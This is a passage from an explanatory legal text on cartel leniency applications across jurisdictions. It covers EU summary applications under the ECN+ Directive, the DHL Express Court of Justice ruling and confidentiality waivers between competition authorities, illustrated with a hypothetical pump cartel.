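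The OECD noted that it was not uncommon for a company to have immunity in one jurisdiction but not in others, and expected such companies to cooperate less fully. The CMA, however, knows of no case in which an applicant's obligations to another authority prevented it from meeting its obligations to the CMA, or the reverse. Even so, a company can meet all its formal obligations and still volunteer less than it would if it had immunity everywhere.

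Authorities try to ease one fear that makes companies cautious about filing, which is that a written confession will end up in a foreign lawsuit. The CMA accepts oral or online applications from companies with a legitimate concern that claimants abroad could obtain their statements. Users of eLeniency cannot copy or print the data. These safeguards help protect Firm A from customers who sue for damages, but it faces a greater risk from a prosecutor who already has Firm B's evidence.

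A company can also be first in line with one authority but not another because its filings described the cartel differently. The ICC advises applicants to keep the same scope in every filing. If Firm A reports pumps and valves in Tokyo but only pumps in Brussels, Firm B may be able to claim immunity for valves in Brussels. Something similar happened to the delivery company DHL, which was first with the European Commission but behind a competitor in Italy's queue for road freight.

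### Filings made just in case

Firm A also sold a few pumps through a distributor in South Africa, and its lawyers cannot tell whether the cartel affected those prices. Filing for a marker there would cost some legal fees, and more people would know about the cartel. Filing is still the cautious choice, because if Firm A doesn't file and the South African authority later finds an effect, it may have lost first place to Firm B.

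Many such filings create work for authorities on cases that may fall outside their jurisdiction. The OECD warned that companies might apply in places where they were unsure the cartel had reached the market, and that the rush to be first could make the information they supplied less valuable. It gave no figures for either problem. Germany received few baseless markers under its lenient rules, but that is little evidence of how often applicants file when they are unsure which markets the cartel reached.

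The CMA's conditions rule out the most speculative requests, such as one based only on a vague fear that prices in Britain may have moved. A company needs a concrete basis for suspecting a cartel and must genuinely intend to admit to one. The CMA also tries to keep each marker as narrow as it can while still protecting the applicant, so that other companies can still report similar but separate cartels.

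If the CMA has more urgent cases, it can keep a valid marker in place without opening an investigation. The applicant must then preserve its evidence, keep track of witnesses who leave the company and maintain secrecy for as long as it wants the protection. Meanwhile, no other company can obtain guaranteed immunity for that cartel. This does the CMA little harm if it would not have investigated anyway. The harm is greater if the first applicant filed only as a precaution and a rival holds better evidence, because the rival now has less to gain by coming forward.

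Authorities at least learn from thin and precautionary filings that a cartel may exist. The OECD also worried that some companies would not cooperate at all in certain jurisdictions, because doing so would increase their exposure elsewhere. If Firm A suspects that Firm B has already reported the cartel to the US authorities, confessing in Japan or the EU may only help the US authorities find Firm A, so Firm A may decide not to confess anywhere.

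## Summary applications in the European Competition Network

Within the EU, Firm A, the pump maker, can avoid some of this work. A company that has applied to the European Commission for leniency can send each national authority a summary application, a short description of the cartel that protects the company's place in that authority's queue until the Commission decides whether to take the case. If the Commission takes the whole case, the company never has to prove the cartel to the national authorities. If it declines, the company can complete its national applications and keep its original filing dates.

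Summary applications and markers both hold a company's place in the queue for leniency. A company asks for a marker because it needs time to finish collecting its evidence. It may file a summary application even when its evidence is complete, because it doesn't yet know which authority will act.

| | Marker | Summary application |
|---|---|---|
| **Parallel filing with the Commission** | Not necessary | Necessary |
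| **Member states affected** | Any number | More than three |
| **Reason for the delay** | The company is still investigating itself | The Commission is still deciding whether to take the case |
| **Deadline** | The authority sets one at the start | None until the authority asks for a full application |

A company will often use both a marker and summary applications. Firm A might have a one-month marker with the European Commission and summary applications with several national authorities, and those applications could remain open long after the month ends.

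### From a model programme to a binding rule

The national authorities and the Commission first tried to solve the problem without legislation. In 2006 they published a model leniency programme that described how each authority in the network should treat applicants and included a standard form of summary application. They later revised it in the European Competition Network's *ECN Model Leniency Programme* (2012).

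Companies had been filing with several authorities at once because the Commission might not take the case. According to the European Competition Network, these filings took companies and authorities a lot of time. But the authorities did not want to lose them altogether, because the filings helped them decide whether to take a case themselves. A summary application gives an authority enough information for that decision and spares the company from submitting all its evidence several times.

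The 2012 revision opened summary applications to companies seeking only a reduction of their fine, so companies could file whatever their position in the Commission's queue or the national one. It did so because a company's position can differ between the two queues. Suppose Firm B is second to apply to the Commission and can hope for a reduction at most. If the Commission leaves Poland to the Polish authority, Firm B may be first there, provided it has filed with that authority.

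The revision also explained that a national authority would acknowledge receipt of the form, reserve the company's place, and confirm that the company would get time to complete its application if the authority later asked for a full one. The authority would not decide whether the company qualified for immunity. In the meantime the company had to assist only the Commission with the investigation, and the Commission alone decided when the company should leave the cartel. This protected applicants from conflicting instructions, such as one authority telling a company to stop attending cartel meetings and another telling it to keep attending until the inspections.

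The company still had to preserve its evidence, keep the application secret, and answer any specific questions from the national authorities. It lost its place if it did not answer fully and quickly. An authority that decided to act could demand all the evidence.

The model programme's main weakness was that nobody had to follow it. The authorities promised only their best efforts to align their own programmes with it, and some could not change their rules because another public body controlled those rules. The programme also gave companies no legal right to the treatment it described. A company therefore had to check in each country whether a summary application would protect it.

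The ECN+ Directive, which the EU adopted in December 2018, required member states to accept summary applications. Article 22 keeps most of the 2012 design but limits what a national authority can demand from applicants while the Commission is still deciding.

### How Article 22 works

A national authority must accept a summary application if the company has applied to the Commission over the same cartel and that application covers more than three member states. Asking the Commission for a marker counts as applying. However, the Commission does not give markers to companies that are too late for immunity, so a company seeking a reduced fine has to file its full application with the Commission first.

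A company has no right to file summary applications if its cartel affects exactly three member states, because that right starts at four. Yet the Commission typically investigates cartels that affect three or more, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2024). The company may therefore not know which authority will take its case, and it may still have to seek a marker or submit a full application in each country.

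**The form.** A summary application has to give a short description of six things:

- the company's name and address
- the other members of the cartel
- the products and territories affected
- how long the cartel lasted and what its members did
- the member states where the evidence is likely to be
- any other leniency applications the company has made or may make, inside or outside the EU.

Article 21 has a similar list for markers. The main difference is that a company requesting a marker explains why it suspects a cartel, whereas a summary applicant gives the likely location of the evidence, which helps the authorities decide who should investigate. A marker applicant also only has to supply the information that is available. Article 22 has no such allowance, so a company that cannot yet estimate how long the cartel lasted may have trouble completing the form.

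The national authority must check whether another company has already filed a summary or full application over the same cartel. If none has, and the applicant's form is complete, the authority must tell the applicant that nobody filed before it. It has no matching duty to tell an applicant that it is too late, although silence would be a strong hint. Article 22 does not mention markers at this step, so read literally, it could let an authority tell Firm A that nobody had filed before it even if Firm B held an earlier marker. An authority that keeps a single queue for markers and applications would presumably check for both.

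**The waiting period.** Once the company has filed its full application in Brussels, the Commission becomes its main contact and directs any further internal investigation. National authorities can ask the Commission how the case is going, but they can ask the company only to clarify any of the six items. The 2012 programme let them ask for further information more freely. Article 22 sets no limit on how long the Commission may take to decide.

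**The call for a full application.** If the Commission tells the national authorities that it will not pursue all or part of the case, the authorities concerned must let the company submit full applications, and each can set a reasonable deadline. An authority can demand a full application before the Commission has decided whether to pursue the case only in exceptional circumstances, when it strictly needs one to define the case or decide who should take it. The company may also choose to submit a full application early.

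If the company meets the deadline, the authority must treat the full application as if it had arrived on the date of the summary application, provided the summary application matches the company's application to the Commission in products, territories and duration. The comparison takes account of any updates to the Commission application, so a company that tells the Commission about a wider cartel can create a mismatch with summary applications it filed months earlier.

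### One cartel in five member states

Suppose Firm A's pump cartel affected Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain. On 12 January, Firm A requests a marker from the Commission and files a summary application in each of the five countries. It completes its application to the Commission on 10 February, and the Commission confirms that Firm A is first in its queue.

Firm B has been cooperating with national authorities instead. It filed a full application in Italy on 11 January, a day before Firm A, and another in Spain on 3 February.

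In June the Commission decides to pursue the cartel in all five countries. It later opens formal proceedings, which remove the case from the national authorities. Firm A therefore never has to follow up its summary applications by sending evidence to any of the five authorities.

Firm B gains nothing from being first in Italy, because only the queue in Brussels now matters. Firm A would likewise have gained nothing from being first in all five countries if Firm B had been first in Brussels. A company short of time should therefore usually file with the Commission first, which Article 22 in effect requires.

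**The Commission drops part of the case.** Suppose instead that in June the Commission keeps the case for Germany, France and Poland but decides not to pursue the cartel in Italy and Spain. The Italian and Spanish authorities both want to investigate, and they give Firm A until 31 July to submit full applications. Firm A submits both on 20 July.

| | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm B's full application** | 11 January | 3 February |
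| **Firm A's summary application** | 12 January | 12 January |
| **Firm A's full application** | 20 July | 20 July |
| **Date that counts for Firm A** | 12 January | 12 January |
| **First in the queue** | Firm B | Firm A |

In Spain, the summary application keeps Firm A in first place, as a marker would have, even though Firm B supplied complete evidence more than five months before Firm A did. Firm A's evidence must still be good enough for the authority to carry out a targeted inspection.

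In Italy, Firm A was a day late, and backdating cannot give it a date earlier than 12 January. It can ask for a reduced fine if its evidence adds significantly to what Firm B has already supplied. Firm A therefore has immunity from the Commission for three countries and a good claim to immunity in Spain, but it faces a fine in Italy for the same cartel.

The procedure saved Firm A from writing five full applications in January, three of which would have been wasted, but the firm still had to enter six queues. The law firm De Brauw (2019) criticised the directive for falling short of the one-stop shop that companies had called for, especially after DHL lost out in Italy despite applying to the Commission.

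### When the cartel turns out to be larger

The backdating condition is riskiest for a company that keeps finding new evidence. Suppose Firm A discovers in March that the same cartel also fixed the price of valves. It tells the Commission but forgets to tell the national authorities, so its Commission application now covers pumps and valves, while its summary applications still cover only pumps.

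On a literal reading of Article 22, the two applications no longer match, so Firm A could lose its January date in Spain for the whole cartel. A more generous reading would let it keep that date for the pumps but not for the valves. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since Firm A told the Spanish authority about the pumps in January. But Firm A would be unwise to rely on it when a short update would remove the doubt.

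The 2012 model programme advised companies in this position to consider updating every national authority where they had filed. Article 22, like Article 21 on markers, does not settle what happens if another cartel member reported the valves to the Spanish authority in February, before Firm A's update.

Adding a territory takes more paperwork than adding a product. If Firm A finds that the cartel also affected Portugal, it needs to file a summary application there, which will count only from the day the Portuguese authority receives it. Because every form lists all the affected territories, Firm A should also update the five forms it has already filed.

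### The language of the form

A company can submit a summary application in an official language of the member state concerned, or in another official EU language if it and the authority agree on one. The same rule applies to markers and full applications. Without such agreements, Firm A has to describe its cartel in German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish on the same day.

The directive is stricter about language than the Commission, which accepts documents in any official EU language. It does not give companies the right to file everywhere in English, even though the European Competition Network had attached an English template to its model programme and promised to be flexible about languages as far as national law allowed.

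Translating six short items is still much easier than translating a full application, which Firm A has to do only in countries where the Commission leaves the case to the national authority. The greater risk is a delay on the filing day while the lawyers find out whether an authority will accept English. They can reduce that risk by asking in advance, without naming the client, which languages the authority usually accepts. By 2012 every authority in the network took anonymous requests for guidance on its programme.

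### Whether the member states complied

Member states had until 4 February 2021 to write the directive into national law, and 22 of them missed the deadline. Only Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania and the Netherlands notified their laws to the Commission on time or shortly afterwards. The Commission opened proceedings against the others in March 2021, and by December 2023 all but Estonia had passed the necessary laws.

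In its November 2024 review, the European Commission reported that every member state now had a leniency programme that followed common rules, although Estonia had yet to adopt the directive's version of them. Some countries had introduced summary applications only because of the directive. Evidently, the model programme had not been enough to make every country accept them, even after more than a decade.

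The review also found that a few national laws still gave authorities too much freedom. Some let an authority ask for more information after a company had filed a summary application. Others let it demand a full application before the Commission had decided whether to take the case, and not only in exceptional circumstances. In such a country, Firm A might have to prepare all its evidence for a national authority in February, only for the Commission to take over the whole case in June. The Commission did not name the countries, so a company's lawyers have to check each national law themselves.

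These findings concern the wording of national laws. The Commission thought it was too early to judge how the directive worked in practice, because many countries had adopted it late. The review therefore gives no figures on how many companies file summary applications, how often the Commission leaves a case to national authorities, or how often those authorities make premature demands. Article 22 clearly reduces the paperwork on the filing day, but nobody has shown that it leads more companies to confess.

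On 23 January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Estonia to pay €400,000 for its delay in implementing the ECN+ Directive, plus €3,000 for each further day without a compliant law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Non-Transposition of the ECN+ Directive in Estonia*. The Commission had asked for €5,220 a day, but the Court set a lower figure, partly because existing Estonian law met some of the directive's requirements.

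The dispute in Estonia was mainly about how to punish companies. The country had treated cartels as crimes and had not used administrative fines for almost 25 years, so officials and lawyers disagreed about whether to create a new system of fines or adapt the procedure for minor offences. Estonia eventually chose a version of the second option, in which the competition authority investigates and asks a court to impose the fine. The amended law took effect on 6 July 2025, according to Estonia's justice ministry. If the daily penalty ran until then, it added about €490,000 to what Estonia owed. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reported no known public cases under the new system.

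The Estonian case concerned a country that had not passed the law at all. For countries that passed defective laws, such as laws that allow premature demands for full applications, the Commission said only that it would keep monitoring them and bring proceedings where necessary.

The Commission is also revising Regulation 1/2003, the law under which it shares cases with national authorities. It consulted the public between July and October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to start agreeing on the text in 2027. Companies file summary applications because they cannot predict who will take their case, so any change that made this more predictable would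 make some of these filings unnecessary.

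## The DHL Express ruling on separate queues

DHL was the first member of a transport cartel to confess to the European Commission, but it missed out on immunity in Italy. The Italian competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), decided that DHL's summary application left out road freight, a gap like the one between Firm A's pumps and its valves. It gave immunity to a rival that had reported the road freight conduct. DHL's appeal led the EU's Court of Justice to rule in January 2016, in Case C-428/14, on how leniency applications to the Commission and to national authorities relate to each other.

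### Two filings, five weeks apart

The cartel was in freight forwarding, the business of arranging the transport of other companies' goods. DHL's parent, Deutsche Post, asked the European Commission for a marker on 5 June 2007. According to the Commission's written submission in the case, *Observations écrites* (2014), Deutsche Post reported infringements in international freight forwarding in general and added details in six further communications by September.

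DHL sent its summary application to the AGCM on 12 July. The AGCM read it as covering only air and sea freight. DHL said the application covered the whole sector and lacked road freight examples only because DHL had not yet found any.

The dates below come from the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016). DHL competed with Agility and with Schenker, which belonged to Deutsche Bahn.

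| Date | In Brussels | In Italy |
|---|---|---|
| **5 June 2007** | DHL applies over international freight forwarding | |
| **12 July 2007** | | DHL files a summary application |
| **24 September 2007** | DHL receives conditional immunity for air, sea and road | |
| **19 November 2007** | Schenker applies over road freight | |
| **12 December 2007** | | Schenker files a summary application on road freight |
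| **20 December 2007** | DHL supplies information about road freight in Italy | |
| **12 May 2008** | | Agility files a summary application on road freight |
| **June 2008** | The Commission decides to pursue only air freight | |
| **23 June 2008** | | DHL expressly extends its application to road freight |

In its June 2008 filing, DHL insisted that it was only adding a new example of infringements it had already reported. The AGCM treated the filing as DHL's first application on road freight, which put DHL third, behind Schenker and Agility.

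AGCM (2011) found that forwarders in the road cartel had agreed price increases through at least 20 meetings between March 2002 and autumn 2007, with the help of their trade association, Fedespedi. From September 2005, Fedespedi's president came from DHL, and the AGCM found that DHL participated in the cartel until 4 July 2007, eight days before the Italian filing. Some people at DHL evidently knew about the cartel, even if those preparing the application did not.

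The AGCM fined 19 companies about €76 million, according to Caravita and D'Urbano (2016), in *I programmi di clemenza come strumento del diritto della concorrenza*. Schenker paid nothing. The company with full immunity would have risked a fine of about €31 million, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Cartello spedizionieri, multa dell'Antitrust* reported. DHL's two Italian companies received fines of €6.8 million in total, after a 49% reduction from about €13.4 million. (The English text of the judgment has the fine falling "to 49%" of the original, which is a mistake.)

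### Three questions and three answers

DHL challenged the decision in the regional administrative court for Lazio and lost. It then appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred three questions to the Court of Justice.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the European Competition Network's instruments, such as its model leniency programme, bind national authorities? | No |
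| Must a national authority read a summary application in the light of the company's application to the Commission, or make enquiries if the national one is narrower? | No, neither |
| May a national authority accept a summary application for immunity from a company that asked the Commission only for a reduced fine? | Yes |

On the third question, DHL argued that the AGCM should never have accepted the summary applications from Schenker and Agility. The 2006 model programme, then in force, mentioned such applications only for companies seeking immunity from the Commission. If Schenker's and Agility's filings were invalid, DHL would be first in Italy even with its June 2008 date.

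The Court of Justice left the Italian courts to decide whether DHL's July application covered road freight, because in a preliminary ruling it interprets EU law and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts. Caravita and D'Urbano took the judgment as confirmation of the AGCM's ranking, but the ranking also depended on what the July application covered. The Council of State upheld the ranking on 20 October 2016, according to a law-firm report co-written by Gabriele Giunta.

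### Should the network's rules bind its members?

On the first question, DHL argued that the AGCM had to follow the network's rules because it belonged to the network and had formally undertaken to respect its principles.

The Court of Justice replied that the network exists for discussion and cooperation and has no power to make binding rules. It had already held in *Pfleiderer* (2011) that the model programme did not bind national courts. DHL argued that this judgment applied only to courts, but EU law allows member states to designate courts as their competition authorities. DHL's reading would therefore have made the programme binding on authorities in some countries but not in others.

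The Court addressed the AGCM's undertaking in only one sentence, saying that it did not change the legal status of the documents. DHL had a fair complaint, because companies plan their filings around what authorities say they will do, and a promise that an authority can drop at will is a poor basis for confessing.

Even so, a binding model programme would probably not have changed the outcome for DHL. The European Commission pointed out that nothing in the programme required an authority to interpret a summary application by reference to the application in Brussels. It allowed an authority to ask for more information but did not require it to. Nor did the programme help DHL much against Schenker, because it expressly let authorities treat applicants more favourably than it proposed.

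### Why the Court found no link between the applications

The Court's answer to the second question builds on five steps:

1. Neither the EU treaties nor Regulation 1/2003 contained common rules on leniency, so national law governed an application to a national authority.
2. The Commission and the national authorities have parallel powers to enforce the EU cartel ban, and each leniency programme is independent of the others.
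3. Applications are part of the programmes under which companies make them, so they are independent too, even when they concern the same cartel.
4. A duty to read a national application in the light of the Commission's would turn the latter into a "main" application and create a hierarchy that the decentralised system does not allow.
5. Applicants have a duty to cooperate, so they must make the scope of each application clear and correct it if the cartel turns out to be different.

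DHL could hardly dispute that the EU had no central leniency system. Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the Court on the case, reached the same conclusion about separate applications. Mondaq's *No one-stop shop for leniency applications* contrasts this with EU merger control, which has a one-stop shop.

The inference from independent programmes to independent applications is weaker. A company could file a summary application in Italy only if it had applied to the Commission or was about to. DHL could reasonably ask why the AGCM should not then interpret the summary application in light of the Commission one. Even if the AGCM had been required to consider the Commission application, it could still have decided for itself whether DHL deserved immunity, so the Court's worry about a hierarchy seems overstated.

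The better reasons for keeping the applications apart were practical. The European Commission rarely sent leniency applications to national authorities, so the AGCM would have had to interpret DHL's filing using a document it did not have.

DHL's approach would also have been unfair to rivals. Under the Italian rules, a summary applicant could ask whether immunity was still available. If the AGCM had told Schenker in December 2007 that it was, and had later used DHL's application in Brussels to give DHL first place for road freight, Schenker would have confessed in return for immunity that was already gone. It would have had no way to find this out beforehand.

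### Who should notice a gap?

The Court of Justice said that requiring authorities to ask about narrower applications would weaken the applicant's own duty to cooperate. DHL in effect replied that it could not describe conduct it had not discovered. That may excuse the July filing, but it does not excuse the later delay. DHL knew enough about Italian road freight by 20 December 2007 to inform the Commission, yet it took another six months to inform the AGCM.

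If DHL had updated its AGCM application on the day it wrote to the Commission, it would still have been eight days behind Schenker, though ahead of Agility. DHL could come first only if its July application already covered road freight or the AGCM had to reject Schenker's filing.

It is unclear how DHL could have secured first place for road freight in July. The European Commission argued that a company has to report a specific cartel to reserve first place, and that another company can still be first for a cartel in a neighbouring sector. But it also said that DHL should have stated that its application covered air, sea and road, or at least asked the AGCM to confirm this. A few words naming road freight would have saved DHL €6.8 million, but only if the AGCM would have accepted them without any facts about the road cartel.

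The AGCM defined the scope of an application by the conduct, the market, the participants and the period, which suggests that merely mentioning road freight might not have been enough. It redacted the details of its reply to DHL in the published decision, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applied that test.

The Commission accepted that special circumstances might oblige an authority to question an applicant, though it saw none in DHL's case. The Court's answer contains no such exception. A national authority may ask about a gap, but EU law, as the Court interpreted it, does not require it to.

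### Second in Brussels, first in Rome

On the third question, the Court of Justice reasoned that leniency programmes should encourage applications, not limit their number. It accepted that a company that was second to apply to the Commission could still receive full immunity in a member state where the Commission did not pursue the case. The Court added that national leniency rules must not undermine effective enforcement of the EU cartel ban, but saw no such danger here.

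The Italian case supports this reasoning. Schenker gave the AGCM documents, the dates and places of meetings, and the names of people who attended, and the AGCM used this material to plan its inspections. If DHL's Brussels application had guaranteed DHL first place everywhere, Schenker could have gained only a reduced fine by supplying it.

The ruling also gives companies that apply second in Brussels a reason to look for gaps in the first applicant's national filings, such as Firm A's missing valves. The first applicant loses some of the time that summary applications were meant to save when it checks its own filings for such gaps.

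Lawyers drew much the same lesson. Willkie's *No one-stop-shop in the EU for leniency applicants* (2016) told companies to cover all the conduct in every relevant jurisdiction. Wolters Kluwer's *DHL Italy* warned that even seemingly minor inconsistencies between applications were risky. After the Council of State's judgment, Giunta added that companies should tailor each application to the authority receiving it. A company therefore has to adapt its applications to local requirements while keeping their scope consistent.

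### Would the ECN+ Directive change the result?

The ECN+ Directive came too late for DHL, so its effect on a case like DHL's has to be inferred from its wording. A company in DHL's position could now rely on Article 22 in court, but each authority still keeps its own queue, and a full national application is backdated only if the summary application matches the one filed with the European Commission.

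The outcome would still depend on what DHL reported in July 2007. The table assumes that DHL completed its Italian application on time and met the other conditions for immunity.

| What DHL told the AGCM | DHL's likely date for road freight | First in the road queue |
|---|---|---|
| Air and sea in July 2007, road in June 2008 | 23 June 2008 | Schenker |
| Air and sea in July 2007, road on 20 December 2007 | 20 December 2007 | Schenker |
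| Air, sea and road in July 2007 | 12 July 2007 | DHL |

The second row is the least certain because, as with Firm A's valves, Article 22 does not specify which date an update takes. If the update took the July date, DHL could overtake Schenker with information it supplied eight days later. The Court's insistence that applicants keep each authority informed weighs against using the July date, as does fairness to Schenker.

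Article 22 does change one part of the Court's reasoning. In 2016 the Court said it was irrelevant whether a summary application accurately reflected the one in Brussels. Now an applicant can lose its date if the two do not match. DHL could argue that an authority that has to compare the applications anyway should resolve any ambiguity in favour of a match. This argument would be stronger than its 2016 one, but Article 22 contains no rule that a broad application in Brussels can widen a narrow one in Italy. Under the same article, national authorities may ask for clarification but do not have to.

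The matching condition could even have left DHL worse off. Italy's programme already backdated full applications in 2007, with no express requirement that the summary application match the Commission's. If DHL's July application covered only air and sea freight, DHL could lose the July date for sea freight too under a strict reading of Article 22.

DHL might have been helped more by the directive's rule that an authority must tell the first applicant that it is first. If the AGCM had told DHL in July 2007 that it was first for air and sea freight, DHL would have had five months to correct its application before Schenker filed. Article 22 does not require the authority to list the products it thinks an application covers, so a careful applicant should ask the authority to confirm them.

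## Confidentiality waivers and information sharing between authorities

The Italian authority ranked DHL without seeing what DHL had told the European Commission. This is normal, because many authorities will not tell another authority who has applied for leniency, or what the applicant said, unless the law compels them or the applicant consents by giving a waiver.

A waiver does not hold a place in any queue, so Firm A, the pump maker, must still file with each authority.

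### Procedural and full waivers

Competition authorities around the world develop common practices through the International Competition Network (ICN). Its *Leniency waiver templates and explanatory note* (2014) provides model texts for two kinds of waiver.

A procedural waiver lets authorities coordinate the steps of their investigations. They may tell each other that Firm A has applied and where the main evidence is likely to be, but may not discuss the substance of what it told them. A full waiver also lets them discuss the substance, including Firm A's evidence and statements.

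| What one authority may tell another | No waiver | Procedural waiver | Full waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An industry may deserve investigation** | Often | Yes | Yes |
| **Firm A has applied for leniency** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Where Firm A says the evidence is** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **What Firm A's statement contains** | No | No | Yes |

Authorities seldom exchange an applicant's documents even under a full waiver, according to ICN's *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* (2020). Each authority normally asks the applicant for a copy instead. A waiver applies only to the authorities it names and to one cartel investigation, and it has no expiry date unless the applicant sets one. It does not allow anyone to show the material to third parties, and the applicant can specify in it how the receiving authority must protect the material.

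The US Department of Justice typically accepts only full waivers, not procedural ones. It believes it can coordinate investigative steps without any waiver, as long as it does not reveal the applicant's identity or information. A company that wants to let the Department discuss only timing may therefore have to choose between a full waiver and none.

Waivers are voluntary, but many authorities treat a full waiver as part of the applicant's duty to cooperate. They expect one for every jurisdiction where the company has made a similar application, unless it has compelling reasons to refuse. The ICN does not define those reasons. The law firm Blakes concluded in *Guidelines on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* that companies should now expect to give a waiver in each jurisdiction where they apply. *Cartel Regulation in Asia and the EU* reports that Singapore's authority went further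 and proposed making a waiver a condition of leniency.

### Coordinating inspections

Authorities want waivers mainly so they can search the cartel members' offices at the same time, before anyone can destroy evidence. A waiver lets them check that Firm A has given each of them the same information. They can then agree on which companies and sites to search, which managers to look for, and whether Firm A should keep attending cartel meetings in the meantime.

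Time zones complicate the plan. If Japanese officials entered Firm B's Tokyo office at 09:00 in January, it would be 01:00 in Brussels, and Firm B's European staff would have several hours to destroy evidence. The authorities could avoid this by starting both searches at 16:00 Tokyo time, which is 08:00 in Brussels, but it would then be 02:00 in Washington. An authority that cannot search at the agreed hour can at least send a legal demand for documents on the same day.

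Waivers remain useful after the searches. While investigating a cartel in tubes for televisions and computer monitors, the Commission and the US Department of Justice discussed whether dates on the documents gave the day or the month first. The answer affected the estimate of how long the cartel had lasted.

Waivers can benefit applicants too. In a large case, one witness may have to give dozens of interviews in different countries, and authorities that talk to each other can schedule several for one trip. They can also avoid fining a company twice for the same sales. In 2018 the Commission fined members of a cartel in the sea transport of cars. Waivers had allowed it to discuss with other authorities which routes to count. It counted routes into and out of Europe, but applied a 50% reduction because part of the service, and so part of the harm, fell outside Europe.

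Closer cooperation can also damage a case. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two defendants whom a foreign authority had compelled to testify. A cooperating witness had seen transcripts of that testimony, and the court held that this had tainted the witness's evidence. US prosecutors typically avoid joint interviews, partly because a court that finds a "joint investigation" may require them to disclose more to the defence. Grand jury secrecy also stops them from sharing much of what they collect without a federal court's permission. Other authorities that share information with US prosecutors under a waiver may therefore receive less than they give.

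### Why applicants hesitate

Firm A has good reason to refuse a waiver allowing the Commission to share information with the US Department of Justice, because Firm B applied there first and the Department may prosecute Firm A. Under a procedural waiver, the Commission could tell the Department the date of the searches and perhaps the address of the building where Firm A keeps its files. Under a full waiver, it could also describe Firm A's confession.

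Firm A might offer full waivers for Tokyo, London and Brasília, where it is first, and refuse one for Washington. But companies are generally expected to give full waivers everywhere they have applied, including where they came second. Firm A would have to argue that the danger of prosecution is a compelling reason for refusing, without knowing whether the Commission will agree.

The danger is greater where a company has not applied at all. If news of the confession reaches South Africa, where Firm A sold only a few pumps, the authority there can open an investigation while Firm B can still take first place. ICN lists this among the main reasons companies worry about confidentiality, along with retaliation from other cartel members and lawsuits by customers.

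Leniency applicants particularly worry about lawsuits in the United States, where customers can bring class actions. EU law forbids national courts from ordering the disclosure of leniency statements in damages cases, but it does not bind American judges. Leniency applicants in the EU must still compensate their victims, and the Commission opposes a British proposal for blanket immunity from damages, as Mondaq's *No Blankets Allowed* reports.

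### Oral statements

A company can reduce its risk from lawsuits by confessing orally rather than in writing. Its lawyer describes the cartel to officials, who record or transcribe the account and keep the recording or transcript. The company then has no copy of its confession to hand over if a customer's lawyers later demand one.

Article 20 of the ECN+ Directive requires national authorities to accept leniency statements orally, or by another method that leaves the statement out of the applicant's "possession, custody, or control". The Commission's eLeniency system serves the same purpose. Applicants can also make summary applications and give waivers orally.

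Confessing orally protects only the statement itself. The emails in which Firm A's sales managers agreed prices existed before the confession, and a court may be able to order the company to produce them. The authority also has a record of what the lawyer said, so any other public body with a right to see the authority's file can still obtain the statement. The rules on who may see that file therefore matter as much as the form of the confession.

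### Sharing inside the European Competition Network

Authorities in the European Competition Network can exchange confidential information without the consent of whoever supplied it, under Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003. If that power applied to leniency statements without limits, a confession in Germany could reach every authority in the network, including those where the company had never applied. Article 31(6) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2019), the ECN+ Directive, therefore allows national authorities to exchange a leniency statement in only two situations:

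- the applicant consents
- the same applicant has also applied for leniency to the receiving authority over the same infringement, and can no longer withdraw the information it gave that authority.

The condition about withdrawal protects a company that was not the first to apply. Suppose Firm A applies in both Germany and Spain, and the Spanish authority replies that Firm B applied first. As long as Spanish rules let Firm A withdraw its application, the German authority cannot send its copy of Firm A's confession to the Spanish authority. Otherwise, Firm A could withdraw its evidence in Spain, but the Spanish authority would still have the confession from Germany.

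Article 31(6) does not distinguish between full and summary applications. Read literally, it could let Germany send Firm A's full statement to an authority that has only a six-item summary, once Firm A can no longer withdraw that summary. The article covers only statements, not emails and other documents that existed before the confession.

The directive gives authorities some of the benefit of a procedural waiver without requiring one, because applicants must disclose their other leniency applications. Spanish officials will therefore learn from Firm A that it has applied in Washington, but they may need its consent to discuss the application with US officials.

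### Sharing with authorities outside the EU

Outside the network, most authorities need a waiver before they can share anything confidential from a leniency applicant. They have more freedom with information from other sources. Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand have laws, known as information gateways, that let their authorities send confidential material abroad without asking the company that supplied it. New Zealand's authority can also interview people and carry out searches for a foreign authority in a case it is not investigating itself, if the two have a suitable cooperation agreement.

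Some governments have agreed to exchange confidential information. The United States and Australia did so in 1999, the EU and Switzerland in 2013, and the Nordic countries in 2017. The sending authority usually wants assurances that the receiving authority will keep the material secret and use it only for the agreed purpose. It may, for example, forbid the use of the material in criminal proceedings.

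Governments can also use mutual legal assistance treaties to request searches and evidence in criminal cases generally. These treaties require the conduct to be a crime at least in the country that asks for help, so an authority whose country punishes cartels only with administrative fines cannot use them. A reply often takes more than a year, which is too slow for planning a surprise inspection.

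The distinction between leniency information and other evidence protects applicants less than it first appears to. Suppose Firm A confesses in Australia, and Australian officials use the confession to search Firm B's office and find emails that incriminate both firms. Because the emails came from Firm B, the Australian authority may be able to send them abroad without a waiver from Firm A. Even before a search, an authority can often tell its foreign counterparts that an industry deserves attention, as long as it does not reveal who applied or what the applicant said. If the industry has only four producers, that warning may be enough for a foreign authority to start looking into it.

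### Austrian prosecutors and the construction cartel

Public bodies in the same country can also obtain leniency statements from one another. Case C-2/23 arose because Austrian prosecutors obtained the statements of two construction companies that had confessed to the competition authority. MLex's *Austria should limit access to whistleblower evidence via public prosecutor, ECJ rules* (2025) identifies the company in the dispute as Strabag.

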